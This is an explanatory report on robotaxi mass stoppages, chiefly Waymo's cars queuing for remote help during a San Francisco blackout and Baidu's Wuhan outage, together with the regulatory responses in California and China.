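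When the power fails, each car meets ten dark signals an hour and handles 95% of them without help. The fleet therefore makes 10,000 crossings in an hour and sends 500 requests for help, on top of the usual 100. Staff answer 300 of those 600 requests, so 300 cars are waiting after an hour. Clearing the backlog would take another hour if no more requests came in, or an hour and a half if the usual 100 an hour continued.

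Requests arrive at ten a minute and staff answer five, so the wait keeps growing. A car that asks for help ten minutes into the blackout waits ten minutes, and one that asks after 50 minutes waits 50. Each car still works normally and succeeds 19 times out of 20, but the 5% of cases that need help now come close together and all go to the same staff. A thousand human drivers would also hesitate at dark signals, but each would decide alone, without joining a queue.

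A small improvement in the cars would make a large difference here. If they handled 98% of dark signals alone, they would send 300 requests an hour in total, and staff could just about keep up. Waymo may have noticed little trouble for hours and then a great deal at about 5 p.m. because requests began to exceed what staff could handle. The sun also set at about that time, which may have made unlit junctions harder to judge, though Waymo does not mention this.

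For simplicity, the example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but it also blocks the road, which can cause other cars to request help.

### Robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. A quarter of the city's 42 incidents involved more than one automated vehicle.

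In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith found it striking that some robotaxis were blocking others. When one car blocks another, the order in which staff answer requests for help matters as well as the speed. Suppose car A stops in the middle of a junction because car B is standing in the road it wants to enter, and B asked for help ten minutes after A. If staff answer in order of arrival, they clear A while it still can't move, whereas answering B first would let both cars leave.

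Smith argues that this kind of jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. He suspects that companies are also poor at sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He calls his explanations of the San Francisco jam speculation, and Waymo has not published the order in which its staff answered requests. His general argument is still sound. Dresner and Stone saw a similar problem in their simulated intersections, where cars at the back of a lane reserved space that the front car needed.

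Waymo has since told the city that it now has a form of triage for operational problems. To address Smith's point, that triage would have to account for which car is blocking which, and whether an ambulance is behind them.

### Tesla's unaffected cars

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that Tesla's robotaxis "were unaffected by the SF power outage". Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its cars completed all their rides that day without interruption.

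That may well be true, but every one of those cars had a human driver. Tesla's filing describes them as Level 2 vehicles, which means the software assists a driver who remains responsible throughout. Waymo's cars are Level 4, with nobody at the wheel. Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* points out that Tesla's drivers could take a car through a dark junction as any driver would. Tesla's driverless operation was also much smaller. Electrek put its Austin fleet at roughly 42 cars, most still supervised, while Waymo was giving 450,000 driverless rides a week.

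A fairer comparison would require knowing how often Tesla's drivers took over at dark signals, which Tesla's filing does not report. The claim does illustrate the value of having a person in each car, since no car has to wait for someone who is busy with another. It was unclear whether the power cut affected Zoox, which ran a small driverless service in the city.

Smith also questions Waymo's classification. He argues that if a car waiting for help pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 might describe it better. A Level 3 car depends on a person who is ready to take over.

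### Waymo's repairs

Waymo made two changes to address the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A product director said in March that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

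The queue example shows why an early alert helps. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. At that point in the example, 275 cars would be waiting, and staff would need more than 80 minutes to clear them even if requests returned to normal at once. With an alert after ten minutes, 50 cars would be waiting, and staff could clear them in 15 minutes.

Marking a region deals with the cause more directly, but it also removes a safety check. If staff had often been telling cars not to go, the cars now have to recognise those dangers alone, but if staff almost always said yes, the check mainly caused delay. Waymo's filing gives no count of how often staff said no.

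The notice also has to reach the cars. Smith notes that a power cut could also take down wireless communication, and then neither remote staff nor a blackout notice could help. An earthquake could easily cause both failures, and San Francisco's emergency planners have to prepare for earthquakes.

### The official follow-up

At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on January 9, 2026, Waymo admitted that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the count of stops three weeks later. San Francisco then asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans, test them in exercises with local agencies and update them as their fleets grow.

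California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles themselves, adopted new rules on April 28. It had begun preparing most of them before the power cut. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet.

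The 30-second rule would have spared dispatchers their long waits on the phone. But it does not limit how long a car may wait for remote assistance, and a car that is already stuck cannot leave when ordered to.

Companies must also now report when a car becomes immobilized and whether several of their cars did so simultaneously, which could help detect correlated failures. However, the definition in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away. Under that definition, more than 96% of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would go unreported, however long they lasted. The CPUC collects data on the shorter stops too, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

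State legislators also passed SB 1246 and sent it to the governor. According to CalMatters, it would require enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once. An earlier version required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that this ratio ignores how many requests the cars send. The queue example supports the objection. If each answer takes two minutes, ten people can handle 300 requests an hour and twenty could have kept up with the blackout, but the ratio would require 333 workers for a fleet of 1,000. Any standard still has to be based on peak demand, because a company that staffs for average demand will not have enough workers in its busiest hour.

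The CPUC has moved more slowly on emergencies. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers exemptions, permits, airports and similar matters but has no heading on stoppages or emergency plans.

### Later mass stoppages

San Francisco had a similar but smaller incident on July 4, 2026. After a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that they blocked traffic in turn. Remote staff could not have solved this by answering faster, because a car with an empty battery cannot move. To prevent this, Waymo would have had to keep cars with little charge away from the expected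 crowd.

The Wuhan stoppage of March 31, when Baidu's robotaxis trapped passengers on elevated roads, was more serious. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), reports began at 8:57 p.m. and the city's fleet numbered more than 1,000. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say* reported that a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, and that police blamed a "system failure". Police said nobody was hurt.

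凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article written a hundred days later, gives a more specific explanation: the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. Several drivers behind them could not avoid a collision. Stopping may be the least risky choice for one car on a quiet street, but it is much harder to justify on a fast road or when dozens of cars do it together. Baidu had not published the cause by September, so this account remains unconfirmed.

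As in San Francisco, the people meant to help were hard to reach. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The passenger had to call more than 20 times to reach customer service.

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. China then stopped issuing new permits for automated vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), so neither Baidu nor its competitors could add robotaxis or enter another city. Authorisations had resumed by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*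 (2026).

A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, requires the car's own system to choose a reasonable course of action when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system may not leave the problem to remote staff. A car that stays stopped in a traffic lane because its request for help has gone unanswered, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco, would probably not meet that requirement.
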